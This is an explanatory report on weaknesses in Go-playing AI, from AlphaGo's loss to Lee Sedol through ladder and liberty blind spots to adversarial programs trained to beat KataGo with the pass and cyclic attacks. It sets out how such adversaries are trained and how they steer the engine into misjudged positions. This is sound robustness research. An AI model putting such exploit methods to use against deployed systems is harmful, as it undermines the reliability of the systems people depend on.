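Even if L10 refutes the wedge, move 78 may have been the best move Lee had. Solomon at first suspected a bluff but withdrew the suggestion, because players agreed that no other move was better and the wedge created the most complications. A player who is behind should prefer a move that loses only to a hard-to-find reply, whether the opponent is a person or a program. So the game doesn't show that Lee had identified a particular weakness in AlphaGo and aimed for it.

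### What the 1-in-10,000 figure measured

Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had calculated a less than one in 10,000 chance that Lee would play the wedge. This figure almost certainly came from the policy network. Google DeepMind says AlphaGo was first trained on thousands of games between strong human players. The figure was therefore an estimate of how often such players would choose this move in this position, not of how good the move was or how likely Lee was to win with it.

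In the search, this probability is the P of the selection formula, which determines how much exploration a move receives. Here is an illustration with invented settings. Let C = 1 and P = 0.0001, and suppose the search has made 100,000 visits to the position before the wedge. If none of them has tried the wedge, its exploration bonus is

1 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.03

After one visit, the wedge's bonus drops to about 0.016. Suppose the leading move has P = 0.5 and 60,000 visits, so its bonus is about 0.003. If the visit to the wedge produced a winning chance just one percentage point below the leader's average (a difference of 0.02 on the scale from −1 to +1), the search will not return to the wedge. A move with P = 0.1 and the same deficit would get about 1,400 visits.

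AlphaGo had therefore probably analyzed the wedge very little before Lee played it. If it had predicted the move, it could have reused the part of the search tree it had already built, but here it had to start almost from nothing.

This explains only part of the failure. Once Lee had played the wedge, its low probability no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could use its whole search to find an answer. It still chose K10, so it must have overlooked or misjudged White's best continuation. Its high estimates up to move 87 suggest that the value network was wrong about the resulting positions too.

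AlphaGo's best-known move is further evidence that a low P alone does not prevent the search from finding a move. In game 2 it played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where human players are taught not to make that kind of move. DeepMind put the chance that a human would play it at the same one in 10,000. AlphaGo found the move anyway because the first few visits returned good scores, which raised its average and led the search to visit it more. The search misses a strong move with a low P if the value network also undervalues the positions it leads to.

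### How DeepMind explained the loss

David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, gave the team's explanation at the press conference after the game. Because AlphaGo improved by playing itself, he said, "it's hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". In his full statement, which beSUCCESS printed, he added that a strong player might be able to push the program into one of these holes, and that internal tests alone were unlikely to find them. Hassabis said the loss would help the team identify weaknesses it needed to fix, according to Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016).

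*Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that Lee believed he had found two weaknesses in AlphaGo, which were that it had more difficulty with Black and that it responded badly to unexpected moves. The difficulty with Black may have had little to do with the program, because the match used a komi of 7.5 points, which is slightly too generous to White by later engines' evaluations.

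Game 5 did not test that idea, because Lee asked to play Black himself, according to *Challenge Match*, a commentary for DeepMind by Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016). The game did offer some support for the second idea. A commentator in Hassabis's log thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4, again in the middle of the board, though according to the log it might also have been a creative new move. AlphaGo recovered and won after 280 moves.

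Lee's one win in five games is, by itself, weak evidence of a blind spot. If AlphaGo had been a 90% favourite in every game, it would still have lost at least one of the five about 41% of the time. The value network's output in game 4 does point to a blind spot, since it stayed near 70% while AlphaGo's position was getting worse. But nobody showed that AlphaGo would misjudge the same kind of position again, or that Lee could create one at will, so this serious misjudgement doesn't establish an exploit.

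### Removing the "delusions"

DeepMind's researchers came to call such errors delusions, meaning that AlphaGo consistently misunderstood a position and kept misjudging it for many moves. In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Silver said that a complex system had to be able to correct its own errors, and that for AlphaGo this meant more reinforcement learning through self-play.

Suppose the value network gives Black a 70% chance in a position that is really lost. If training games reach this position and Black keeps losing, each result pulls the estimate down. The search then begins to avoid the moves that lead there. The improved program plays new games, which expose other errors that training can correct in the same way.

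Self-play corrects such an error only if the training games contain the refutation. If the policy network gives the refutation a probability of one in 10,000 and the value network wrongly evaluates what follows, neither copy of the program will play it often. Black then goes on winning from a lost position, and the training data appear to confirm the wrong estimate. AlphaGo Zero, the version that DeepMind announced in October 2017, reduced this problem by adding random noise to the policy probabilities at the start of each search during training, so the search sometimes tried moves to which the network gave a very low probability. A refutation that needs several such moves in a row would still be rare.

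Self-play worked well for joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over centuries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Silver's description of how AlphaGo Zero, during its 40 days of training, discovered the joseki that humans play. It later dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which professionals now study. Corner openings occur in every game, so self-play has millions of chances to test them, but it provides far less practice in rare fights in the centre.

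### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's later versions produced these results:

| Version | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master, 2016–17 | Professionals, in online games | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | The version that played Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

At the event where it beat Ke Jie, AlphaGo also defeated a team of five leading Chinese professionals who could discuss their moves. The team, pictured in Google's *AlphaGo’s next move*, included Zhou Ruiyang, one of the two professionals who had helped analyse the Lee Sedol match for DeepMind.

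These scores show that the new versions were far stronger than any human and rarely, if ever, lost games because of weaknesses like the one in game 4. They are less informative about rarer weaknesses. If professionals had been able to beat Master in one game out of 20, it would still have won 60 in a row about 5% of the time. The online games were mostly fast, and each professional played only a few, so nobody had much chance to study the program and return with a plan.

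AlphaGo Zero's results are even less informative on this point. Its 89–11 score against Master corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points, but Master was playing normal Go, not searching for positions that Zero misjudged. Master had also learned largely from self-play, so it might have avoided the same unusual positions. A program can be hundreds of Elo points stronger than its predecessor and still misjudge positions that never arise in their games.

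An opponent would have needed to play many games against the same version, as Gailly did with his commercial copy of HandTalk. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, and withdrew it from competition after the match with Ke Jie. Other groups soon copied AlphaGo Zero's method and published their programs, so anyone could test them. Most of these programs learned without the built-in information about ladders that the earlier AlphaGo had.

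## Ladders and miscounted liberties in self-taught Go programs, 2017 to 2021

The ladder is one of the first tactics Go beginners learn, yet programs that could beat professionals kept misjudging it. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the result depends on stones far from where the chase starts.

### A ladder move by move

Go players label the columns A to T, leaving out I, and the rows 1 to 19. Suppose Black has a stone on D4, White has stones on C4, D3 and E3, and it is White's turn.

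| Ply | Move | Black's remaining liberties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White D5 | 1 (E4) |
| 2 | Black E4 | 2 (E5, F4) |
| 3 | White F4 | 1 (E5) |
| 4 | Black E5 | 2 (E6, F5) |
| 5 | White E6 | 1 (F5) |
| 6 | Black F5 | 2 (F6, G5) |

Every white move puts the black stones in atari. Black can save them only by extending to the last liberty, which gives them two liberties again. After four plies the pattern repeats one point further up and to the right. White has to attack from the correct side each time. If White played ply 3 at E5 instead of F4, Black could extend to F4 and have three liberties.

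On an otherwise empty board, Black runs out of room in the opposite corner, and White captures the whole group on ply 59. If Black already has a stone on Q16, the fleeing group joins it on ply 46 and escapes. White's stones are then scattered and weak, which often loses White the game. Players call a stone like the one on Q16 a ladder breaker.

People find ladders easy because neither side has a real choice until the end, so they only need to look along the diagonal. Some just check whether any stone lies in a strip six points wide ahead of the ladder, a shortcut players describe in MikeKyle's 2018 online discussion, *Deep learning and ladder blindness*.

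MCTS adds one position per visit, so it needs about 60 visits to follow a ladder across the whole board, and more in practice because it also spends visits on other moves at every step. Solving the ladder once does not help much, because the search has to work through it again in every other variation where it occurs. A person would reread it only if a new stone were played near its path.

A network could in principle judge a ladder without any search, but the networks of this period were stacks of blocks that each updated every point using only nearby points. Each block could carry information at most two points in any direction. A network with five blocks could therefore carry it about ten points, which is not far enough to connect D4 with Q16.

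### Leela Zero and shared blindness

The original AlphaGo did not have to learn to read ladders, because its network received two inputs marking the moves that would capture stones in a ladder and the moves that would escape from one. DeepMind dropped these inputs from AlphaGo Zero because it wanted to show that a program could reach the top level without hand-made help. Leela Zero, which volunteers trained on their own computers, and Facebook's ELF OpenGo were open-source programs that reproduced DeepMind's method, and they also left the inputs out.

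In January 2018 Leela Zero was about as strong as an amateur 1 dan. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), Uberdude pointed to a game on a public Go server in which it got into ladder trouble against a human. In another example from the same source, it played a stone in the path of a ladder as if to break it, but the ladder still worked. The ladder was only about eight points long, and one player suggested that the move's consequences were beyond the range of Leela Zero's small network at the time.

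Self-play was slow to correct such mistakes. Bill Spight, another participant in the discussion, thought this was because neither copy of the program could predict whether a ladder would work. They would rarely play one out, so the training data would contain few examples of how ladders end. Better play doesn't necessarily supply more examples, because strong players on both sides know the result in advance and seldom play a ladder out.

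A network that cannot read ladders can still learn a general rule about them. Players noticed that Leela Zero tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing. Both rules are wrong in many positions. Leela Zero's was partly reasonable, because a high policy probability makes the search examine the ladder and reject it if it fails. But this helps only when the ladder starts at or near the current position, since one that first appears several moves into a variation may get too few visits for the search to reject it.

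### What ELF OpenGo learned in 20 million games

In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Tian, Ma and colleagues measured how ladder play developed during training. Their main training run used 2,000 graphics processors to generate about 20 million self-play games. For the test, they collected 100 games containing ladders, all played by an earlier version of the program on a public server for Go programs. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections. They ran networks from different stages of training on these positions and counted the wrong moves.

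The program's error rate on ladders rose and fell throughout training. Its ladder play generally improved while the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of data changes the network, stayed constant. Play got worse when the researchers reduced that rate, then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move usually helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training. Tian and colleagues concluded that it never fully mastered ladders. They suspected that this type of network is poorly suited to the task and memorises particular situations instead of learning a general rule.

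These mistakes did ELF OpenGo very little harm against people. The earlier version played 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, who had unlimited time, and won them all. The program's estimate of its chances sometimes dropped suddenly during these games, which Tian and colleagues attribute partly to the professionals' use of ladders. The professionals could reach this blind spot in a game, but they could not hold on to the advantages they gained, because the program was strong enough to recover.

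### Seven Leela Zero networks and two ladders

The most detailed tests of Leela Zero came from an Australian 3-dan amateur, xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, an online discussion from about March 2020. xela took seven networks from different stages of the project, with between 5 and 40 blocks, and gave each one 2,000 visits in four situations. Each network had to choose a move as the attacker and as the defender, both in a ladder that worked and in one that a distant stone broke.

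Only the oldest network, number 45, misjudged the working ladder. As the attacker, it often tried to give atari from the wrong side, and it chose a different move over the ladder. One of its lines followed the ladder across much of the board, but one good result hardly changed the average. When xela then let the network run for a million visits, it used 967,909 of them on the wrong move, which it gave a 37.5% chance of winning, and 13,831 on the ladder, which it gave 35.4%.

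Network 91 chose correctly, but its estimate of who would win could be badly wrong until the very end of the chase. One move before the ladder ended, the network gave Black, the fleeing side, a 69% chance of winning. After White's next stone, it gave White a 100% chance.

The broken ladder produced a stranger pattern. The attacker should not start it, so a good network will play elsewhere.

| Network | Blocks | Policy probability of starting the ladder | Visits to that move | Choice |
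|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | Played elsewhere |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | Played elsewhere |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | Played elsewhere |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | Started the ladder |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | Started the ladder |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | Started the ladder |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | Played elsewhere |

The smallest networks got the right answer, but the stronger 10-, 15- and 20-block networks did not. Network 57, for example, needed a little over 500 visits before it switched to another move. Network 116 gave the defender's escape a probability of 6%, so the search tried it only 34 times. The search followed the chase for a few steps and stopped at a position that the network scored as 79% for White, well before reaching the stone that would have saved Black.

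The 10-block network's range of about 20 points was enough to reach the ladder breaker, so range alone does not explain the failure. According to xela, these networks had become good enough to dismiss unpromising moves quickly but not good enough to detect the distant stone.

The 40-block network avoided the mistake with almost no search. xela thought a bigger network might have solved the problem but wanted to test more positions. Another participant in the discussion, Dave Sigaty, soon found a failure in a later network, number 266. In his position, Black answers the start of the ladder by playing a ladder-breaking stone in the far corner. White should deal with the broken ladder, but the network chose a local reply in the corner. After 1.3 million visits, the search had tried Black's escape from the ladder only three times. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, White's estimated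 chances began to fall within 2,000 visits.

As with Lee Sedol's wedge, the policy network presumably gave the escape a very low probability, and the value network's error in evaluating the ladder kept the search from returning to that move. Adding visits helps very slowly, because the exploration bonus grows only with the square root of the total number of visits.

### Where Leela Zero's network stores its judgement

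In 2023 researchers examined the internals of Leela Zero's 40-block network to find out how it judges ladders. They made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present, and ran the network without search. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and about 3% with one.

They looked for the parts responsible by running the network on a board with no breaker and replacing some of the network's internal values with those from the matching board that had one. If this lowers the probability of continuing the ladder, the replaced values carry information about the breaker. The network has 256 channels, each storing one number for every point on the board. Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks, which changed only 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, produced 79.9% of the full effect (measured on the logarithm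 of the probability). The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

The signal appeared about as early as information from the breaker could have reached the start of the ladder. But channel 118 reacted in nearly the same way after the researchers moved a stone to remove the ladder, so it does not detect ladders. Later blocks must combine its signal with other information, and the researchers did not work out how.

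The finding was also quite narrow. It applies to ladders running in one diagonal direction, and the network seems to have learned separate channels for the other three. The tests used ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network was much worse at judging shorter and longer ones. A person who understands a ladder in one direction understands it in all four, and at any length. The finding supports the suspicion of Tian and colleagues that such networks learn particular situations, although it comes from a different program.

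*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used the internal values of two Go networks to predict which Go terms human commentators would use about a position. Of the four patterns it covered, ladders were by far the hardest to predict. They were easier to predict from the network trained by reinforcement learning than from the one trained to imitate human moves, which often played ladders wrongly.

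### KataGo's ladder inputs

KataGo brought back hand-coded ladder information, which AlphaGo Zero had dropped. Its creator, David Wu, wrote ordinary program code that reads ladders and passes the results to the network along with the positions of the stones. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) lists four ladder inputs for each point. Three mark stones that a ladder can capture now, or could have captured one turn ago or two turns ago, and the fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. The network no longer has to connect distant parts of the board by itself to read a ladder, and the code repeats the reading for every position that the search reaches.

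Sigaty gave his position to a KataGo network with only 15 blocks, and it handled the ladder correctly within 252 visits. Wang and colleagues describe the ladder problem as solved in KataGo, and add that this kind of remedy works only for flaws the programmer knows about and can write code for.

The ladder inputs' contribution to KataGo's strength is harder to determine. Wu trained a version without any of the Go-specific inputs and without two small rules about passing. It needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same rating, but he did not test the ladder inputs separately. Vargo reported in *KataGo V1.3* (March 2020) that KataGo had beaten one of the last Leela Zero networks 37–13, with 1,600 visits a move for each side. KataGo differed from Leela Zero in many other ways, so the score does not show how many games ladders decided.

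The inputs also have a drawback. Occasionally a player should chase stones in a ladder that doesn't work, because the chase places stones that kill another group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol won a famous game this way. A network whose inputs show that the ladder is broken gives the chase a lower probability, so the search may miss it. Wu accepted this because ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times more common.

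### A ladder that later KataGo networks misread

The inputs did not remove every ladder mistake. In December 2021 sunshower, in *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, posted a position that had come up about six months earlier in a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo's preferred move relied on a ladder that failed. The highest-rated 40-block network of the time still recommended this losing move after more than 500,000 visits. An older 40-block network, from an earlier training run, handled the ladder correctly.

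Wu replied that KataGo was misreading a ladder-breaking tactic deep in the variation. He did not consider this a true blind spot, and said he would see whether the position could be useful in training. Code that reads ladders can determine whether a simple chase succeeds, but probably won't find every clever way to interrupt one.

sunshower suggested that further training might introduce new blind spots. One position can't establish that, but it does show that a network with a higher rating can be worse at a particular ladder. ELF OpenGo's error rate had risen and fallen in a similar way during training.

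By the usual test, ladders came close to being an exploit against programs without ladder inputs, but no series of wins is known. The programs misjudged a recognisable class of positions, and one player in the 2018 discussion said it was very easy to lead Leela Zero into a bad ladder from a common corner opening. A human could profit from the mistake when Leela Zero played at amateur level, but once these programs were stronger than professionals, one lost ladder was often not enough to beat them. Larger networks then made simple ladder errors rarer, and KataGo's ladder inputs nearly eliminated them. Nobody seems to have found a way to make a program learn ladders completely by itself. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still gives ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders as an example of the flaws in self-taught programs.

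### Large groups with too few liberties

In 2018 Leela Zero's users collected positions in which the program failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or that a move would put it in atari. A person can easily count a group's liberties by tracing its outline. Leela Zero received only the positions of the stones, so its network had to add up the liberties along a group that might wind across half the board. It handled small groups well but made mistakes with big, irregular ones.

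The outcome of a fight depends on how many moves the opponent needs to capture a group, so the network probably does not learn a literal count of liberties. Suppose a group has two liberties, but the opponent must connect some stones before safely filling one of them. Capturing the group then takes three moves. A network trained to predict good moves and winners will learn rough rules for this, which can fail for shapes that rarely occur in its games.

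Another online discussion, *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, describes a related mistake in a handicap game against the program PhoenixGo. Leela Zero's network 203 had estimated its winning chances at up to 90%, but then did not detect the danger of filling one of its own liberties, even with the search raised to 10,000 visits. Wang and colleagues note that programs sometimes missed a capture only a move or two away, in positions that an intermediate player would easily judge correctly.

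These were mostly chance discoveries. To exploit the blind spot, an opponent would have had to get the program to build a large, awkwardly shaped group and then run it short of liberties, and nobody at the time published a method for doing so.

KataGo again provided the answer as an input. The input marks every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. Wu had tested liberty inputs before and found that, as far as he could tell, blind spots about short liberties disappeared completely. Leela Zero's developers kept to their principle of giving the network no human concepts, and the project stopped in 2021 without such inputs.

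KataGo's input marks groups that have one, two or three liberties, but it doesn't distinguish a group with four liberties from one with ten. The network still has to estimate how safe such groups are, and the cyclic attack later succeeded because KataGo badly overestimated the safety of groups that form a ring.

### The flying dagger

The flying dagger is a corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It can follow when a player invades the corner at the point three lines from each edge, a move AlphaGo had made popular. In *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), Wu wrote that it was arguably more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two corner openings long known for their difficulty. Some of its tactics were "outright blind spots" even for programs, unless they had special training.

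Some variations require unusual moves, and a player who misses one falls behind. Programs seldom try such moves in self-play, so they are slow to correct the error, as with the misjudgements that DeepMind called delusions.

An opponent can bring this about much more easily than a large, awkward group, because it starts within the first dozen moves. The program still has to accept the invasion and play the usual replies, but the opponent can then choose the difficult lines.

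KataGo's developers addressed the problem by changing the games it learned from. According to the release notes for its *Experimental Neural Nets*, 5–10% of the training data used starting positions from human games and other outside sources. In some of these, a "hint" marked a move that might be unexpectedly good, and the training program made the search examine it more deeply. KataGo then played on against itself, so it still learned from its own results but practiced positions that it would hardly ever have reached from an empty board. The developers included many flying dagger positions to improve its play in them.

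Wang and colleagues list the flying dagger among the problems that KataGo solved, and say that other programs still played some variations badly. A later experiment suggests that KataGo solved it by training on special positions. *Adversarial policies in Go*, from the research organisation FAR AI, describes a game in which the professional Ryan Li started the flying dagger on moves 8 to 12 against a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. FAR AI had trained the program without KataGo's special positions, and the weakness appeared again. Shin Jin-seo, one of the four professionals who had lost to ELF OpenGo, has also used the opening in a handicap match against a program.

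## Programs trained to beat one Go engine, 2022 and 2023

People found the weaknesses with ladders, liberties and the flying dagger by playing against Go engines or going through their games. They rarely managed to use one to win repeatedly against a program at full strength. In the early 2020s researchers used a second program, the adversary, to find weaknesses by training it only to beat one engine, the victim. The victim does not change during this training, so the adversary can try an idea against it thousands of times. Gailly had done something similar by hand with his copy of HandTalk.

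### Best responses and meaningless stones

In game theory, a best response is the strategy that does best against a particular opponent. Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind sought to estimate exploitability by learning best responses. An opponent whose way of playing is fixed acts like part of the environment, so a program can learn to beat it by ordinary trial and error. Their program searched with MCTS but used the opponent's own network to choose the opponent's moves. Its results give a lower bound on exploitability, since a better-trained program might win more often.

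In Go, the program by Timbers and colleagues won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits a move. The copy's strength is hard to judge because DeepMind never released it or tested it against people. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in several ways, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly better than any human. In an earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues traced the exploit to mistakes about passing and scoring at the end of the game.

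Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for positions that an engine misplays instead of training an opponent. They took positions from real games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, which had to lie inside one side's territory and change the winning chances by no more than ten percentage points. They used a strong KataGo network with 800 visits as the judge. In one example, Black could kill a large white group by playing at E1. With extra stones at B19 and P1, KataGo searched 50 positions and played E11 instead, which saved four black stones but probably lost the game.

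Researchers added stones to positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With 50 visits a move, KataGo responded to at least one altered position from 13 of the games with a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. With only one added stone, this happened in 4 games. Three amateurs checked a sample of 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them.

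This happened partly because KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves and relies heavily on the last one. When Lan and colleagues changed the record of the E1 position so that White's real last move came last again, the network found E1 without any search. They acknowledged they had no way to steer a game into these positions, and suggested training an opponent to do so.

### How the adversary learns

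Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo. Like any other player, their adversary can only place stones or pass. Its one advantage is that it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, though it cannot inspect the network's parameters. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it has to beat, and starts from random play. It trains in much the same way as KataGo, but on games against that network, and it learns only from its own moves because imitating KataGo's would teach it to play like KataGo.

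The search also has to change, because ordinary MCTS assumes the opponent will look for the best reply. In Wang and colleagues' version, the adversary chooses its own moves with the usual selection formula, but on the victim's turns the search picks a move at random according to the probabilities from the victim's policy network.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends, and KataGo's policy network gives the defence a probability of 10%. Ordinary MCTS soon discovers that the defence works and sends most of its visits there, so the trap's average falls towards −1. The adversary's search keeps choosing the defence only 10% of the time, and the trap scores

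0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

The adversary program chooses moves that lead the engine into a mistake. Levy and Kasparov had also chosen moves for their effect on a particular kind of opponent, but they had to guess how the computer would reply.

This method treats the victim as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs a full search for each of the victim's replies, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues used the simpler method for training and most of their tests.

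An adversary that starts from random play would lose every game against a top engine and have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength. The curriculum for their main attack began with an early 6-block KataGo network and went through ten stronger ones, all without search. It then used only the strongest network and increased that network's search in steps, from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary advanced to the next victim when it won more than half of its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

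The researchers trained two adversaries that use different attacks. The table compares their training with KataGo's, with computing measured in days on one V100 graphics processor.

| Program | Training games | Computing (V100 days) | Share of KataGo's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 56.6 million | At least 15,881 | – |
| Pass attack | 92,000 | 20.4 | 0.13% |
| Cyclic attack | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 14.0% |

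In training, the cyclic adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo but used 14% as much computing, because each game takes a lot of computing when the victim searches thousands of positions before every move. After about half of that computing, the adversary was already winning 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

### The pass attack

The first adversary takes one corner of the board, leaves the rest to KataGo, and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones but, according to FAR AI, it passes before it has finished securing its territory. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and wins on points.

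The adversary wins because the games were scored by computer under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a player an empty area only if no opposing stones border it. The adversary's corner contains no KataGo stones, so it counts in full. KataGo gets nothing for the large empty areas that touch the adversary's scattered stones.

Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of its games this way. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of them and found that KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move before the end, its network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points, but it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86.

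Several Go players objected in the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that this was only a trick with the scoring. When two people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting, so KataGo would have won the published games under any rules that people use. Lan and colleagues likewise wrote that the adversary still lost under realistic judging.

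One of the researchers replied in the same discussion that KataGo had trained under these rules. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and these rules were at least as common in its training as any others. They remove dead stones automatically only from territory surrounded by stones the opponent could never capture, even if their owner passed on every turn. KataGo's territory in these games did not qualify. Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents.

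Another participant accepted most of this but questioned whether KataGo had had a chance to learn it, since such positions may be very rare in self-play. He also thought it made little practical difference, because even a short search shows what happens if both players pass. The results support the second point. When the adversary modelled KataGo's search accurately, it won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits a move, but only 8% with 16, and it could not beat KataGo with 32 or more. The network did misjudge these positions under its own rules, so the exploit was real, but it worked only against KataGo with almost no search, which few people use.

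Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely safe territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. With both using 2,048 visits, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original, so the patch barely affected KataGo's normal strength.

The patch created a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. The patched KataGo sometimes had to play there because it had no other move and was not allowed to pass. In one position, the original passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version filled a shared liberty and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, but it lost to the original KataGo.

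### How the cyclic attack works

The patch was meant to make the adversary find a strategy other than passing. At first in the second training run, the adversary beat only weak early networks, and the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, could not identify a consistent method. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the strongest network without search by getting it to build a large group with few liberties. Leela Zero's users had noticed the same weakness in 2018. The adversary's attack failed against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps on, most of the large groups were rings, and by about 500 million the adversary was beating KataGo with search as well.

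The attack has four stages:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, which is the cyclic group.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the ring's remaining liberties, inside and outside, and captures the whole group.

KataGo usually has several ways to save the ring. It can capture the small group inside, capture some of the stones outside, or connect the ring to another of its groups. The attack works because KataGo rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late.

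FAR AI published a typical game with Pelrine's analysis. The adversary played White against the patched KataGo, which searched 1,600 positions a move. White's opening moves were poor, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90%. At move 20 White began to build the small group, a square of four stones that any strong player would consider dead. White played most of its other moves close to the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspected that this helped White later, because KataGo often didn't answer moves in an area where it was already strong.

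At move 74 White started to use the "dead" stones to surround the ring of black stones around them, which took more than a hundred moves. Black could still have saved the ring at move 189 and would then have won by a large margin. Pelrine thought even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. Black played elsewhere, and after that the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

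In most of its losses, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In one game against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the estimate instead went from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250 and above 99% again at move 254. It swung three more times, finally to below 1%, before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. AlphaGo's estimate had also stayed high for too long after Lee Sedol's wedge, but professionals found that fight difficult too.

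### Ten million visits

The adversary searched 600 positions a move in all of these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original KataGo show that the attack does not depend on the patch. KataGo is already far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and a search of 10 million visits takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. The win rate at 10 million visits is less precise than the others because it comes from 50 games, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also had to run 1,024 searches in parallel to finish these games in a reasonable time, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.

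More search does help KataGo. Pelrine chose ten lost games in which KataGo had used 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in five of these positions with 50,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. But the games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits.

The final adversary, which had trained against much deeper searches, set traps that took more moves to complete. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in 25 of the earlier adversary's games. Pelrine also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

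Surrounded rings are the kind of "soft trap" that Ramanujan and colleagues had thought possible in Go. The value network wrongly scores many positions inside the trap as won for KataGo, so a larger search mostly adds more of the same errors.

The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits. In 5 of those, it reached a winning position but then let the ring escape, apparently because its search assumed that KataGo would reply without searching. When it modelled KataGo's search more accurately, it found a winning move in all 5 positions, and in 2 of them it needed to simulate only 10 visits for each reply. A better adversary could therefore exploit the same weakness more often than the win rates in the table suggest.

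Without this improvement, more search did not help the adversary, which did best with 128 to 600 visits a move. The adversary built rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

The cyclic attack meets every condition for an exploit. KataGo consistently misjudged surrounded rings of stones, and the adversary could create these positions from an empty board and won hundreds of games with them. People had used KataGo for years as an opponent and for analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

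### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues tested whether other programs shared the weakness by playing the same adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves. According to FAR AI, Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000, enough for either to beat the best humans.

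The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Two of the published wins against Leela Zero were by 354.5 and 367.5 points. A board has 361 points and the komi was 6.5, so the adversary had taken the entire board in both.

These rates are low, but a player of the adversary's general strength should never win such a game. The rates probably reflect the adversary's limits more than the other programs' resistance. The adversary had learned to rely on how KataGo tends to play during the hundred or more moves needed to build and surround a ring, and a program that plays differently can spoil the plan without detecting the danger. People have since beaten both programs with the cyclic attack by hand, which shows that both also misjudge rings.

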